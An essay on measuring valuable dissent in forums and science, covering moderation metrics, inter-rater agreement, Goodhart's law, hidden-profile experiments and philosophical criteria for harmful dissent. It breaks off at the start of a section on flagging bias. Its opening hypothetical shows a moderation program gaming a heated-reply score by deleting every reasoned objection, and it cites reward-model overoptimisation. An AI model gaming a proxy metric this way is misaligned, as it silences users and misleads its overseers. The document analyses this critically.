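# Measuring valued dissent and telling it apart from noise, trolling and bad faith

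## Why a system that reduces conflict needs a measure of good dissent

Dissent is an objection to a conclusion or plan that most of a group accepts, whether the group is a jury, a company, a scientific field or an online forum. It's often unwelcome because it takes time and much of it is mistaken, but it's also one of the main ways a group finds out that it is wrong. Valued dissent is dissent that leaves the group better informed or improves its reasoning, whether or not the dissenter is right.

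Forums and workplaces now rely partly on software to reduce conflict by filtering comments, ranking them or intervening in arguments. Such a system can reduce conflict by removing the objections the group most needs to hear. Preventing that requires a way to tell useful dissent from the rest, preferably one that a program can compute. Researchers have tried measuring tone, argument quality, novelty, added information and whether the dissenter later turned out to be right.

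A moderation program scored only on reducing conflict can get its best score by deleting reasoned objections along with provocations. Suppose a forum has 100 comments on a proposal, of which 60 agree, 20 object and give reasons, and 20 are meant to provoke. The forum's owners score the program by counting heated replies, and fewer is better. Each provocation draws three heated replies, half of the reasoned objections draw one each, and agreement draws none. The forum has 70 heated replies if the program deletes nothing, 10 if it deletes the provocations, and none if it deletes all 40 disagreeing comments.

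The particular numbers don't matter much. If a reasoned objection draws an average of *h* heated replies, deleting the 20 objections along with the provocations removes a further 20*h* heated replies. Since *h* can't be negative, deleting all 40 comments always scores at least as well as deleting only the provocations, and it ties only if no reasoned objection draws a heated reply. That's unlikely. *Spiral of Silence* (2025), a study of how moderation affects what people write, points out that a post without any toxic language can still provoke severe backlash by disagreeing with its readers. The argument assumes that deletions don't start fights of their own. They may well, but the program can also delete comments that complain about deletion.

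The obvious fix is to add a fixed penalty for each deletion, but this would protect mild objections and still lose some of the serious ones. Suppose the penalty for a deletion is slightly larger than the penalty for one heated reply. The program then keeps any objection that draws at most one heated reply and deletes those that draw two or more. The objections that make people angriest will often be the ones aimed at what the group is most attached to, so some serious objections will be deleted.

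*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) formally models a related trade-off. It measures free speech by the fraction of content that a filter leaves up. The filter that best reduces distortion (roughly, the harm from users strategically reshaping what they post) cuts where content is densest, while preserving speech favors a cut nearer the margins, so it's difficult to find a filter that does best at both. But the speech measure counts every surviving comment equally, so deleting the 20 objections gives the same score, 80%, as deleting the 20 provocations. The program needs a penalty that depends on the value of the deleted comment.

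Real moderation software errs towards removal, at least in the cases people catch. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven was part of a dispute, in which different moderators made opposite decisions on the same item. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the item 95% of the time, whereas humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. In one case a bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a topic filter matched the letters "tren". The 95% isn't an error rate, because a bot's removal only counts as disputed if another moderator contradicts it. The sample is also limited to communities that volunteered to publish their logs, most of them political or otherwise controversial.

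Logs don't record objections that people never post. *Spiral of Silence* stresses that people anticipate moderation when they decide what to write. The 20 objectors on the forum above might stop posting, and the program would then get a perfect score without deleting any objections.

### Five messages to a launch team

The forum example cheated a little, because it came with the comments already sorted into reasoned objections and provocations. In practice the sorting is the hard part. Imagine a team about to launch a home thermostat. Most members want to go ahead, and five messages arrive:

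1. A rude warning backed by data: "Whoever picked this date is an idiot. Nine of the 200 test units overheated. It's in the log."
2. A polite, reasoned objection: "I'd rather we waited a month. Two people run support, and the last launch brought 900 requests in a week."
3. An irrelevant remark: "The coffee machine on the third floor works again."
4. An endless run of courteous questions: "Thanks, so helpful! Could you say how you define 'ready'? And is there a source for that?" The sender has had the answers twice and keeps asking in order to wear the team out.
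5. An insult: "This team couldn't ship a brick." The sender wants a fight and doesn't care about thermostats.

| Message | Content | Tone | Intent | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rude warning | Test data | Hostile | Stop a bad launch | The team learns of a fault, if it reads past the first sentence |
| Polite objection | A reason and a figure | Friendly | Delay the launch | A better-informed decision |
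| Irrelevant remark | Nothing about the launch | Friendly | Chat | Almost none |
| Courteous questions | Nothing new | Friendly | Exhaust the team | Lost hours |
| Insult | Nothing | Hostile | Provoke | A quarrel |

No column can replace another. Sorting by tone, for example, groups the warning about overheating with the insult, and the courteous questions with the polite objection.

The usual words for bad contributions also refer to different things. Noise is about content, and means a contribution that carries no usable information about the question, whatever its author intended. Trolling is about intent, since a troll posts to provoke or disrupt and doesn't care about the question. Bad faith means arguing while concealing one's aim, or without any readiness to respond to reasons. A contribution can be trolling without being noise, as when someone posts the overheating figures just to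 enjoy the panic but still tells the team something it needed to know.

Most research definitions of trolling depend on intent, which readers can't see. *Modeling Trolling in Social Media Conversations* (Mojica, 2016) therefore separates what a commenter intends, whether the commenter hides it, what each reader takes the intention to be, and how the reader responds. Mojica collected Reddit comments that had at least one reply containing the word "troll", and only about half of those comments turned out to be trolling. *when should we argue* (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2026) instead uses the word to mean arguing fervently for views one doesn't hold, which needn't involve rudeness. *Deeper into Argumentative Bullshit* (Mukerji and Mannino, 2022) takes up a related idea from the philosopher José Ángel Gascón, that of an arguer who doesn't care whether the reasons they offer support their claim.

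People also disagree about what bad faith means. The essay *"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* defends the narrow definition in its title. On that definition, a zealot who admits that nothing could change their mind is arguing in good faith. A wider definition also counts unwillingness to respond to reasons as bad faith, so it includes the zealot. The wider definition is more useful for measurement because a moderator can sometimes test for that unwillingness by giving someone reasons and seeing how they respond.

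The courteous questions are an instance of what internet users call sealioning, after a 2014 web comic in which a sea lion follows a woman home and politely demands evidence for her opinion of sea lions. Claeys (2024), in *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment*, argues that sealioning doesn't require malice. Claeys's main case is a 2020 Belgian television interview in which the host repeatedly asked the actress Sachli Gholamalizad whether her experiences of racism were real. The host seemed eager to learn, but Claeys still classes the interview as harassment because its effect was hostile. Claeys has a point, since a team loses the same hours whether or not the questioner means well. But a test based only on effect could also count an honest sceptic as a harasser. Someone who keeps asking the thermostat team for its test data is tiring too, but may be the most valuable person in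 the discussion. Philosophers have proposed criteria for when dissent does harm, and those criteria have to deal with cases like this one.

### Reliability, validity and counting errors

Any measure of these things can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the degree to which different judges, or repeated measurements, give the same score. Validity is the degree to which the score tracks what it's supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. A count of heated replies could be very reliable, with everyone who counts getting the same number, and still be a poor measure of whether a discussion is going well.

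Chehbouni and colleagues report that LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to score or label text, often blur criteria that should be separate, such as fluency and relevance. A judge that blurred tone and content in the same way could mark down the overheating data because the sentence before it was rude. Comparing the judge with human raters helps only if the human ratings are valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they always are.

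The standard measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa. Judges who are guessing will agree some of the time, as McHugh explains, so kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each label 10 of 100 comments as trolling, and five of those comments are the same. They agree on 90 comments (five that both call trolling and 85 that neither does), so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

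That number is realistic. In *Dimensions of Online Conflict*, Canute, Jin and colleagues (2023) had annotators read Twitter conversations. Kappa was 0.65 when they judged whether the last message contained conflict, and 0.44 when a different set of annotators judged whether conversations were productive conflict, hateful conflict or neither. The samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people find it easier to spot conflict than to say whether it's productive. Mojica's two annotators agreed much more on intent, at 0.79, but they had trained together and could discard any case they weren't confident about.

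By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses these bands, though it describes them as arbitrary.

Two more quantities describe how well a program finds a category. Precision is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category that the program flags. Here is the program that deletes all disagreement, treated as a detector of provocations:

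| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provocations | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reasoned objections | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Agreement | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The program's precision is 20/40, or 50%, and its recall is 20/20, or 100%. It classifies 80 of the 100 comments correctly, against 56 expected by chance, so its kappa with the correct labels is 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55. By the usual convention this is "moderate" agreement, even though the program has silenced every objector. The damage is visible only because the table counts reasoned objections in a separate row, and filling in that row requires a way to recognise them.

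### What happens when the measure becomes a target

Even a decent measure of valued dissent would be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise or reward it. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

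Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and the hardest to escape. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. A score can be written as *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is the true quality of a contribution and *E* is measurement error, both counted from their averages. If the two are independent and follow the same bell curve, each supplies half of the score on average, so a contribution that scores *p* above average has an expected quality of *p*/2. An objection that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, even if the judges are unbiased. If the bell curves have different variances, the expected quality is *p* times Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)).

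The top scorer still has the highest expected quality in this case, provided that every score is equally noisy. That's doubtful for dissent, because an unfamiliar objection is probably harder to judge than a familiar one. If the error on unfamiliar objections has three times the standard deviation of quality, its variance is nine times as large, and an unfamiliar objection that scores *p* has an expected quality of only *p*/10. A prize for the highest raw score would then mostly reward the judges' mistakes. For example, an unfamiliar objection that scores 6 has an expected quality of 0.6, while a familiar one that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.

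This result also depends partly on the assumption of a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. With long-tailed errors, pushing the score ever higher can be useless for the true goal or even harmful.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which anyone observed the proxy working. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed agents, notes that this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. The heated-reply count is an example. Ordinary threads with fewer heated replies may well be better discussions, but a thread with none may be one where nobody dares to object, and data from ordinary threads gives little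 warning of that.

Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a correlation without acting on its cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising language models against a learned score, illustrates it with answer length. If informative answers happen to be longer, the scoring model may reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, suppose that teams whose members object often also make better decisions, because people in those teams feel safe saying what they think. A manager who sees the correlation and demands one objection from everybody at each meeting will get the objections without making people feel any safer.

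Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody else with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as an example, named after a possibly untrue story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A company that pays for every flaw its engineers report before a launch gives them a reason to leave flaws in. Other adversaries only need to learn what the score rewards. The sender of the courteous questions already writes in the friendly tone that a civility score would favour, and could add a few figures to score well on evidence too.

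## What dissent contributes and when it does harm

The warning about overheating thermostats was useful because it was true. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people also benefit from objections that are false. He gave four reasons for leaving people free to contradict an accepted opinion. The opinion may be wrong, and anyone who silences its critics assumes it can't be. A mostly mistaken objection may contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never have to defend it hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. Eventually they may forget what it means and just repeat the words.

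Only the first reason requires the dissenter to be right. But Mill thought people need to hear opposing arguments from somebody who believes them, not only from their own teachers. He drew his evidence mostly from the history of religion and philosophy. Psychologists have since tested the narrower claim that disagreement helps a group find the right answer even when everyone in it starts out wrong.

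### Groups whose members hold different facts

The tests use a set-up called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't, and no member can identify the best option without learning what the others know. When every member had all the information, 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when it was divided among the members.

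Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used a hidden profile to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having somebody in the group who is right. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes of similar importance, such as good concentration or a reputation as a know-it-all, but each student read only six of the ten:

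| | Candidate C | Candidates A, B and D (each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full record | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| What one student reads | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

All three students read the same good points about A, B and D, but each read different bad points. For C, they read the same bad points and mostly different good ones. In pretests, 87% of people who saw the full record chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one student's share.

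The students memorised their sheets, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything back. The experimenters then formed groups based on those preferences. They told each group that its members had some unique information and that one candidate was clearly best, and required a unanimous decision.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
| --- | --- |
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
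| Members disagree and nobody prefers C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree and one prefers C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone has the full record | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The 26% is important because nobody in those groups began with the right answer, yet they found it more often than the groups that began in agreement. It made no difference to the solution rate whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

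The advantage seems to come from longer and fuller discussion. Groups with any disagreement talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. One unanimous group mentioned no information at all and stopped once its members had compared preferences and found that they agreed. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues controlled for how much a group discussed candidate C, the effect of disagreement on the decision almost disappeared.

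In groups where one member disagreed with the other two, the whole group talked more, but the dissenter didn't mention significantly more information than the others did. A program that scored each message or speaker separately could therefore easily give the dissenter no credit for the group's better decision.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and about three quarters of the groups that disagreed without a supporter of C still chose wrongly. The experimenters also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, because the supporters of C had to be students who already preferred C. Those students may have been better judges in general, which would inflate the 62%. Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 and didn't find it. In their study, 12% of the groups with disagreement solved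 the problem, against 24% of those without. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the earlier study tried to create disagreement through the information it handed out, which worked imperfectly, whereas they formed groups from preferences that people had stated. That's a good reason to trust the later result more, but it comes from a single experiment with students.

The laboratory conditions also favored dissent. All the students stood to gain from the right answer, which gave them a chance to win a music voucher, and no discussion lasted longer than 55 minutes. Outside the laboratory, some dissenters gain if the group stays wrong, and they can keep a dispute going for decades.

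### How dissent can slow a group down

In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) describe two ways dissent can hold back knowledge. It can force researchers to keep answering objections they have already answered, and it can make them afraid to study certain topics or state their conclusions as strongly as they think they should.

Their main example is the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, which the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues published in 1998. Two critics from outside climate science attacked it in 2003 and 2005, and climate scientists soon found serious errors in both attacks. The objections still reached newspapers and politicians. In 2005 Joe Barton, a US congressman, sent Mann letters demanding computer code, lists of funding sources and a detailed account of his research. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost a lot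 of research time. The evidence for the second effect, fear, is weaker. Some scientists have said that colleagues held back from strong claims in case sceptics attacked them, but Biddle and Leuschner accept that the size of this effect needs more research.

This is consistent with Mill. Answering an objection for the first time can teach people why they believe what they believe, but the tenth answer takes about as much work and teaches them very little. It is hard to say in general when dissent has stopped being worth answering. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no existing criterion meets the demanding standard they set, which is to reliably identify harmful dissent without also catching legitimate dissent.

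### Responsiveness and motive

*When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller, 2021) summarises Helen Longino's proposed norm of uptake, under which dissent is inappropriate when dissenters keep holding their view without taking up criticism of it. The thermostat team's courteous questioner breaks this norm by repeating questions that have already been answered.

The norm works less well against an opponent with a research budget. From the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, tobacco companies paid for research and advocacy denying that smoking causes lung cancer or that passive smoking does harm. Such a company can appear responsive by answering each criticism with another study for as long as it has the money. De Melo-Martín and Intemann ask who should judge whether dissenters' concerns are genuine, and when a community may stop engaging with them. The philosopher Kirstin Borgerson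 has replied on Longino's behalf that action requires less certainty than knowledge does. If a government can restrict smoking while scientists are still arguing, tobacco companies have less incentive to manufacture doubt, but scientists still don't know when they can stop replying.

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, looks at motive instead. According to Miller, she considers dissent inappropriate if the dissenting scientists act in bad faith and have a conflict of interest because acceptance of the consensus could cost them or their sponsors money. The tobacco industry fits this description well. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, cites an internal industry memo containing the line "doubt is our product". But outsiders rarely see such memos while a dispute is going on.

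Financial interest alone is a poor guide to whether dissent is harmful. Drug companies make money from AIDS treatments and childhood vaccines, so a test based only on money would cast suspicion on the scientists who are right about HIV and vaccines. Self-interest can also help science. Biddle and Leuschner cite Philip Kitcher's argument that scientists who want credit for a discovery spread out over different research strategies, which is good for the field. Biddle and Leuschner find it plausible that dissent does harm when its *only* motives are political or economic, but they object that this criterion leaves out sincere climate sceptics and that it's extremely hard to show that anybody has no other motive.

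Oreskes accepts that industry-funded research can be valuable if scientists disclose conflicts of interest and examine the work critically. Miller replies that the proposal then depends entirely on critical examination, which makes it the same as Longino's. That seems right as a point about definitions, but a conflict of interest could still be a useful reason to check a study more carefully.

### Who pays if the dissenters are wrong

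Biddle and Leuschner's own account starts from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, rather than from motives. In an example they take from the philosopher Richard Rudner, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. Deciding how much evidence is enough therefore involves judging consequences, and researchers can bias that judgment towards the interests of whoever pays them.

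Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles oestrogen, used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This made a false alarm less likely, which suited the manufacturers, but it also made the studies more likely to miss a real danger to the public. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, and none of the industry-funded ones did.

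Biddle and Leuschner conclude that dissent from a hypothesis *H* is detrimental to knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting *H* is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research is intolerant of risks to producers, at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different parties.

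The tobacco case meets all four conditions, as Miller shows. The mistake led to illness and death, the research used dubious standards, the companies profited in ways that harmed public health, and smokers and the people around them suffered most of the harm.

Biddle and Leuschner's test for harm to knowledge includes consequences outside science because bad research slows science down when powerful people have a reason to spread it. No industry stands to gain from bad research against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, for example, so nobody will hack physicists' emails or summon them to Congress to answer it. Biddle and Leuschner accept that their conditions therefore depend on how society is organised, and that research that does harm in one society might do none in a society that kept industry from promoting it. This is a problem for measurement, because nobody could tell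 from the text of an objection alone whether it meets the conditions.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann object that the account leaves out obvious cases. Denying that HIV causes AIDS, or doubting the safety of childhood vaccines, hurts the companies that make the drugs and vaccines, so it doesn't protect producers at the public's expense. Even climate scepticism is a less clear case than it seems, since it harms companies that sell alternative energy while helping those that sell fossil fuels.

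As Miller notes, these cases don't strictly refute the account. Biddle and Leuschner offered their four conditions as sufficient and explicitly declined to offer necessary ones, so dissent can be harmful without meeting all four. A counterexample would have to meet all four and do no harm. As a classifier, a correct set of sufficient conditions has perfect precision, but its recall could be anything. The omissions still matter a great deal in practice, because a moderator who used the four conditions as a complete test would judge HIV denial acceptable.

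Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, argue that severe consequences and non-scientific agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do harm, and contribute to it only in some circumstances. They argue that skewed research and its effective spread to the public produce the harm across many circumstances. Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, adds that economic interests and other non-scientific considerations are inescapable in any science that bears on policy, so their presence can't distinguish bad dissent from good.

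These two factors handle HIV denial better. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, based health policy on the dissenting view, which was a very effective way to disseminate it. *Protecting Science from Abuse Requires a Broader Form of Outreach* (Chan, Higgins and Porder, 2005) describes his position as a threat to proper treatment of the disease. Biddle and Leuschner also think that harm depends on dissemination, so the disagreement with them is narrower than it first appears. They treat industry's power to spread research as a background fact about present-day society, whereas Le Bihan and Amadi build dissemination into their account. Le Bihan and Amadi's approach seems better because it also covers dissent that spreads without industry backing.

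Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps the original four conditions but treats each as a matter of degree and has the judge weigh them together. Vaccine doubt could then count as harmful because it scores very high on severe consequences and poor standards, even if it scores near zero on protecting producers. This is closer to how a practical measure would work, and it lets a verdict change as the evidence does. But it also removes a safeguard, because the original account required dissent to meet all four conditions before anyone could call it detrimental. Two judges who agreed on every score could now reach opposite verdicts because they weighed the scores differently.

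Miller replaces the conditions about producers with broader ones. On this account, dissent is inappropriate if it fails *any* of three requirements:

- **Political legitimacy.** A politically legitimate process must have produced the dissenting view and, where relevant, made it a basis for public action. Miller suggests that this could rule out massive lobbying, for example.
- **Fairness.** The risks and benefits of accepting the dissent must fall fairly on different groups in society.
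- **Workable evidential thresholds.** The standard of evidence must allow meaningful claims and must not knowingly rule out certain results in advance.

The last requirement allows some variation. Scientists conventionally accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when none exists, and Miller thinks 6% would have served as well but 45% would be useless. Miller also describes an industry researcher who found that nearly all ladybugs died within eight days of eating a genetically modified corn. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybugs.

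The fairness requirement applies easily to tobacco, but HIV denial causes a problem. The deniers claim that the *treatment* causes the symptoms of AIDS, so in their view doctors impose an unfair risk on patients. Miller proposes accepting the risk account of whichever side is more likely to have knowledge. A consensus probably rests on knowledge if the researchers use terms in the same way and share basic assumptions, the evidence comes from several different methods, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Miller argues that the consensus on HIV meets these conditions, and that a few scientists' personal investment in their theory, together with political support, best explains the dissent.

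This makes the test depend on the consensus on the very point the dissenters dispute. Miller's partial answer is that an outsider can check how varied the evidence and the researchers are without first settling what causes AIDS. But a group could pass those checks and still be wrong, and a dissenter who noticed would then fail the fairness requirement because of the group's mistake.

Another objection is that unfair or illegitimate dissent may be true. Suppose that patients lobby relentlessly, with money from a rival drug company, for recognition of a side effect that turns out to be real. They might well fail the legitimacy requirement, yet doctors would be better informed if they listened. Miller replies that all scientific research involves value judgments, so flawed values lead to flawed claims. That works for the ladybug experiment, where the researcher's choice determined the result,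 but it's less convincing when the lobbying starts after the data have been collected. If valued dissent is dissent that leaves a group better informed, it includes the patients' campaign.

### Correct criteria and usable ones

A criterion can be correct even if nobody could apply it reliably before a dispute is over. Biddle and Leuschner acknowledge that a criterion based on depraved motives might be true but of little use, because nobody can establish the motives. Their own condition about standards has the same problem. De Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, since one group may see a signal where the other sees noise. The 2005 attack on the hockey stick graph was partly a dispute of this kind, over which patterns in the data the analysts could discard. Climate scientists rejected the attack quickly, but the journal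 article that Biddle and Leuschner cite as confirming the error is from 2007.

The treatment of Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, is a current example. Medical guidelines recommend antibiotics for 10 to 28 days. Some patients, doctors and researchers believe that perhaps 10–20% of treated patients have lasting symptoms, that the infection may persist, and that much longer courses sometimes help. The mainstream view, based mainly on several randomised trials, is that longer courses don't help. They can also have serious side effects, especially when given intravenously. Prominent experts have called the dissenting view "antiscientific, baseless and unethical".

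Elliott thinks the case is harder than this suggests. Some of the trials found temporary benefits, such as reduced fatigue. In at least some trials, many patients had already taken a lot of antibiotics, so they may have been less likely to improve. The trials tested one antibiotic at a time, while doctors who favour long treatment often combine several. Critics also say the trials were too small to detect a benefit reliably. And there are many reports of individual patients who recovered dramatically.

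The criteria give no clear answer here. If the dissenters are wrong, patients will suffer side effects for nothing, which is a severe consequence. But whether the dissenters violate scientific standards is itself in dispute. They aren't obviously protecting any producer from risk. Clinics that offer long treatment may profit from it, but insurers often refuse to cover it and save money by doing so, so a conflict-of-interest test could count against either side. Many of the patients most at risk from the treatment are also asking for it, so it's hard to say that the risk falls on them unfairly.

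Vaccine doubt rests on a superficially similar argument. Some parents point to children who seemed to develop autism soon after a vaccination, and they give these cases more weight than the large studies that found no connection. A rule against preferring individual cases to systematic studies would count against both groups. The two cases differ in the quality of the studies, which only somebody who knows the research can judge. Elliott suggests that a claim can be worth investigating, or worth mentioning to a desperate patient, without being a good basis for public policy.

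Even a correct criterion would lead to many false accusations if people sometimes misapplied it. Biddle and Leuschner think dissent in science is usually fruitful, so suppose that 10 of 100 dissenting papers are harmful, and that reviewers classify harmful and legitimate papers correctly 90% of the time. They will flag 9 of the 10 harmful papers and 9 of the 90 legitimate ones, so half of the papers they flag will be legitimate.

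Accusing a dissenter of bad faith can also do harm. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, publicly questioned some claims that anti-smoking groups made about secondhand smoke. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he writes that he was accused of taking tobacco money and expelled from a policy discussion list. The tobacco industry's record made the accusation easy to believe, and the accusation would have discouraged others from checking whether his objections were right.

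Kappel (2018), in *Dissent*, argues that people who call dissent unreasonable are usually also saying how others should treat it, so the label is often a political act. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy, and would rather work on public trust in science. Calling dissent unreasonable can still be justified, and it was accurate for the tobacco companies, but the prevailing side usually has more power to get its labels accepted. Mill thought that the worst offence in an argument was to brand one's opponents as bad people, and that holders of unpopular opinions were especially exposed to this.

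When people use human labels to build or test a measure of harmful dissent, the judges may agree closely only because they all belong to the prevailing side. A high kappa would then be no evidence that they had labelled the dissenters correctly.

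## Judging tone and intent from the text

Software that judges comments depends on human labels too, either to learn from or to check its answers against. Researchers usually build it in four steps. First, they write a codebook, a set of definitions and examples for labelling comments. Several people then use the codebook to label a sample, and the researchers combine their labels. Next, they either train a classifier to predict the labels from the text or paste the codebook into the prompt of an LLM judge. Finally, the program scores new comments, usually from 0 to 1, and a cut-off turns each score into a decision.

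Perspective API, Google's comment-scoring service, has an experimental score for constructiveness. According to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024), between 3 and 10 raters tagged each training comment, and the label was the share who called it constructive, so six tags out of ten gave 0.6. The scores are easy to misread as measuring how much merit a comment has, when the labels measure how many raters saw merit in it. An objection that every rater finds mildly useful gets a higher label than one that half of them find decisive and the other half can't follow.

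Errors also build up when one classifier's output feeds another. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) counts a comment as toxic if Perspective scores it at 0.5 or higher. A second classifier, trained on 500 hand-labelled comments, then labels whether the toxicity is aimed at a target. The human coders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.682, but the classifier agreed with their final labels at only 0.487. The researchers still needed the classifier because they had 30,044 toxic comments to sort.

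### Rude comments and constructive ones

Toxicity classifiers detect insults, profanity, personal attacks and slurs. An early study of news comments suggests that they are a poor way to separate worthless comments from useful ones, because the two groups differed only slightly in toxicity. In *Constructive Language in News Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) had crowd workers label comments for constructiveness and toxicity. Of the constructive comments, 17.89% were toxic, compared with 21.42% of the non-constructive ones.

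Suppose a site has 100 constructive comments, 100 non-constructive comments and a perfect toxicity filter. The filter would delete about 21 of the non-constructive comments and 18 of the constructive ones. Its precision at detecting non-constructive comments would be 54%, compared with 50% for deleting comments at random, and its recall would be 21%.

Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Good Conversations Online*, measured constructiveness directly. Their codebook for Yahoo News comment threads labels it separately from agreement and from the type of conversation. A thread of continual, heated disagreement can count as constructive if people exchange ideas or information somewhat respectfully. For example, a thread in which commenters argued throughout about corporate taxes qualified, but not one in which two people arguing about immigration ended up telling each other that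 their points weren't valid.

Trained editors found it hard to judge whether a thread was constructive. Their agreement was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters, compared with 0.80 on whether a comment expressed agreement or disagreement with somebody. Yahoo had removed hate speech and abuse before the editors saw the threads, so the sample left out many of the cases where tone and content conflict most.

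Later datasets labelled constructiveness and toxicity separately. *SMTCE* (2022), a set of tests for Vietnamese language models, describes one with 10,000 comments, each labelled for both. The first classifier for this dataset scored 78.59% on constructiveness and 59.40% on toxicity, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. Toxic comments were much rarer in the data, which probably explains much of the gap.

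But the definition of "constructive" can itself include tone. Perspective defines a constructive comment as one that makes specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation". By this definition, the rude warning to the thermostat team isn't constructive, however specific its data. The definition does at least require some content, so the remark about the coffee machine fails too.

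Bassi, Marino and colleagues (2025), in *Old but Gold*, separate the style of a comment from whether it agrees with the comment it answers. They scored 2,387 YouTube comments about immigration as follows:

| Type of reply | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Constructive disagreement | +1 |
| Constructive agreement | +0.5 |
| Neutral or rephrasing | 0 |
| Destructive agreement | −0.5 |
| Destructive disagreement | −1 |

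This is one of the few scales on which a good objection scores higher than good agreement, but the two annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.37. The best classifier had an average F1 of 60.6% over the five categories and found 57% of the constructive disagreement. The best language model reached 55.1%, but Bassi and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and current ones may well do better. Better models won't fix the labels, though, and when annotators disagree this much, it's hard to know how many of a classifier's apparent mistakes are real.

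### Whose comments get flagged

Toxicity filters make more errors on some kinds of speech than others, and several of those kinds are common in dissent.

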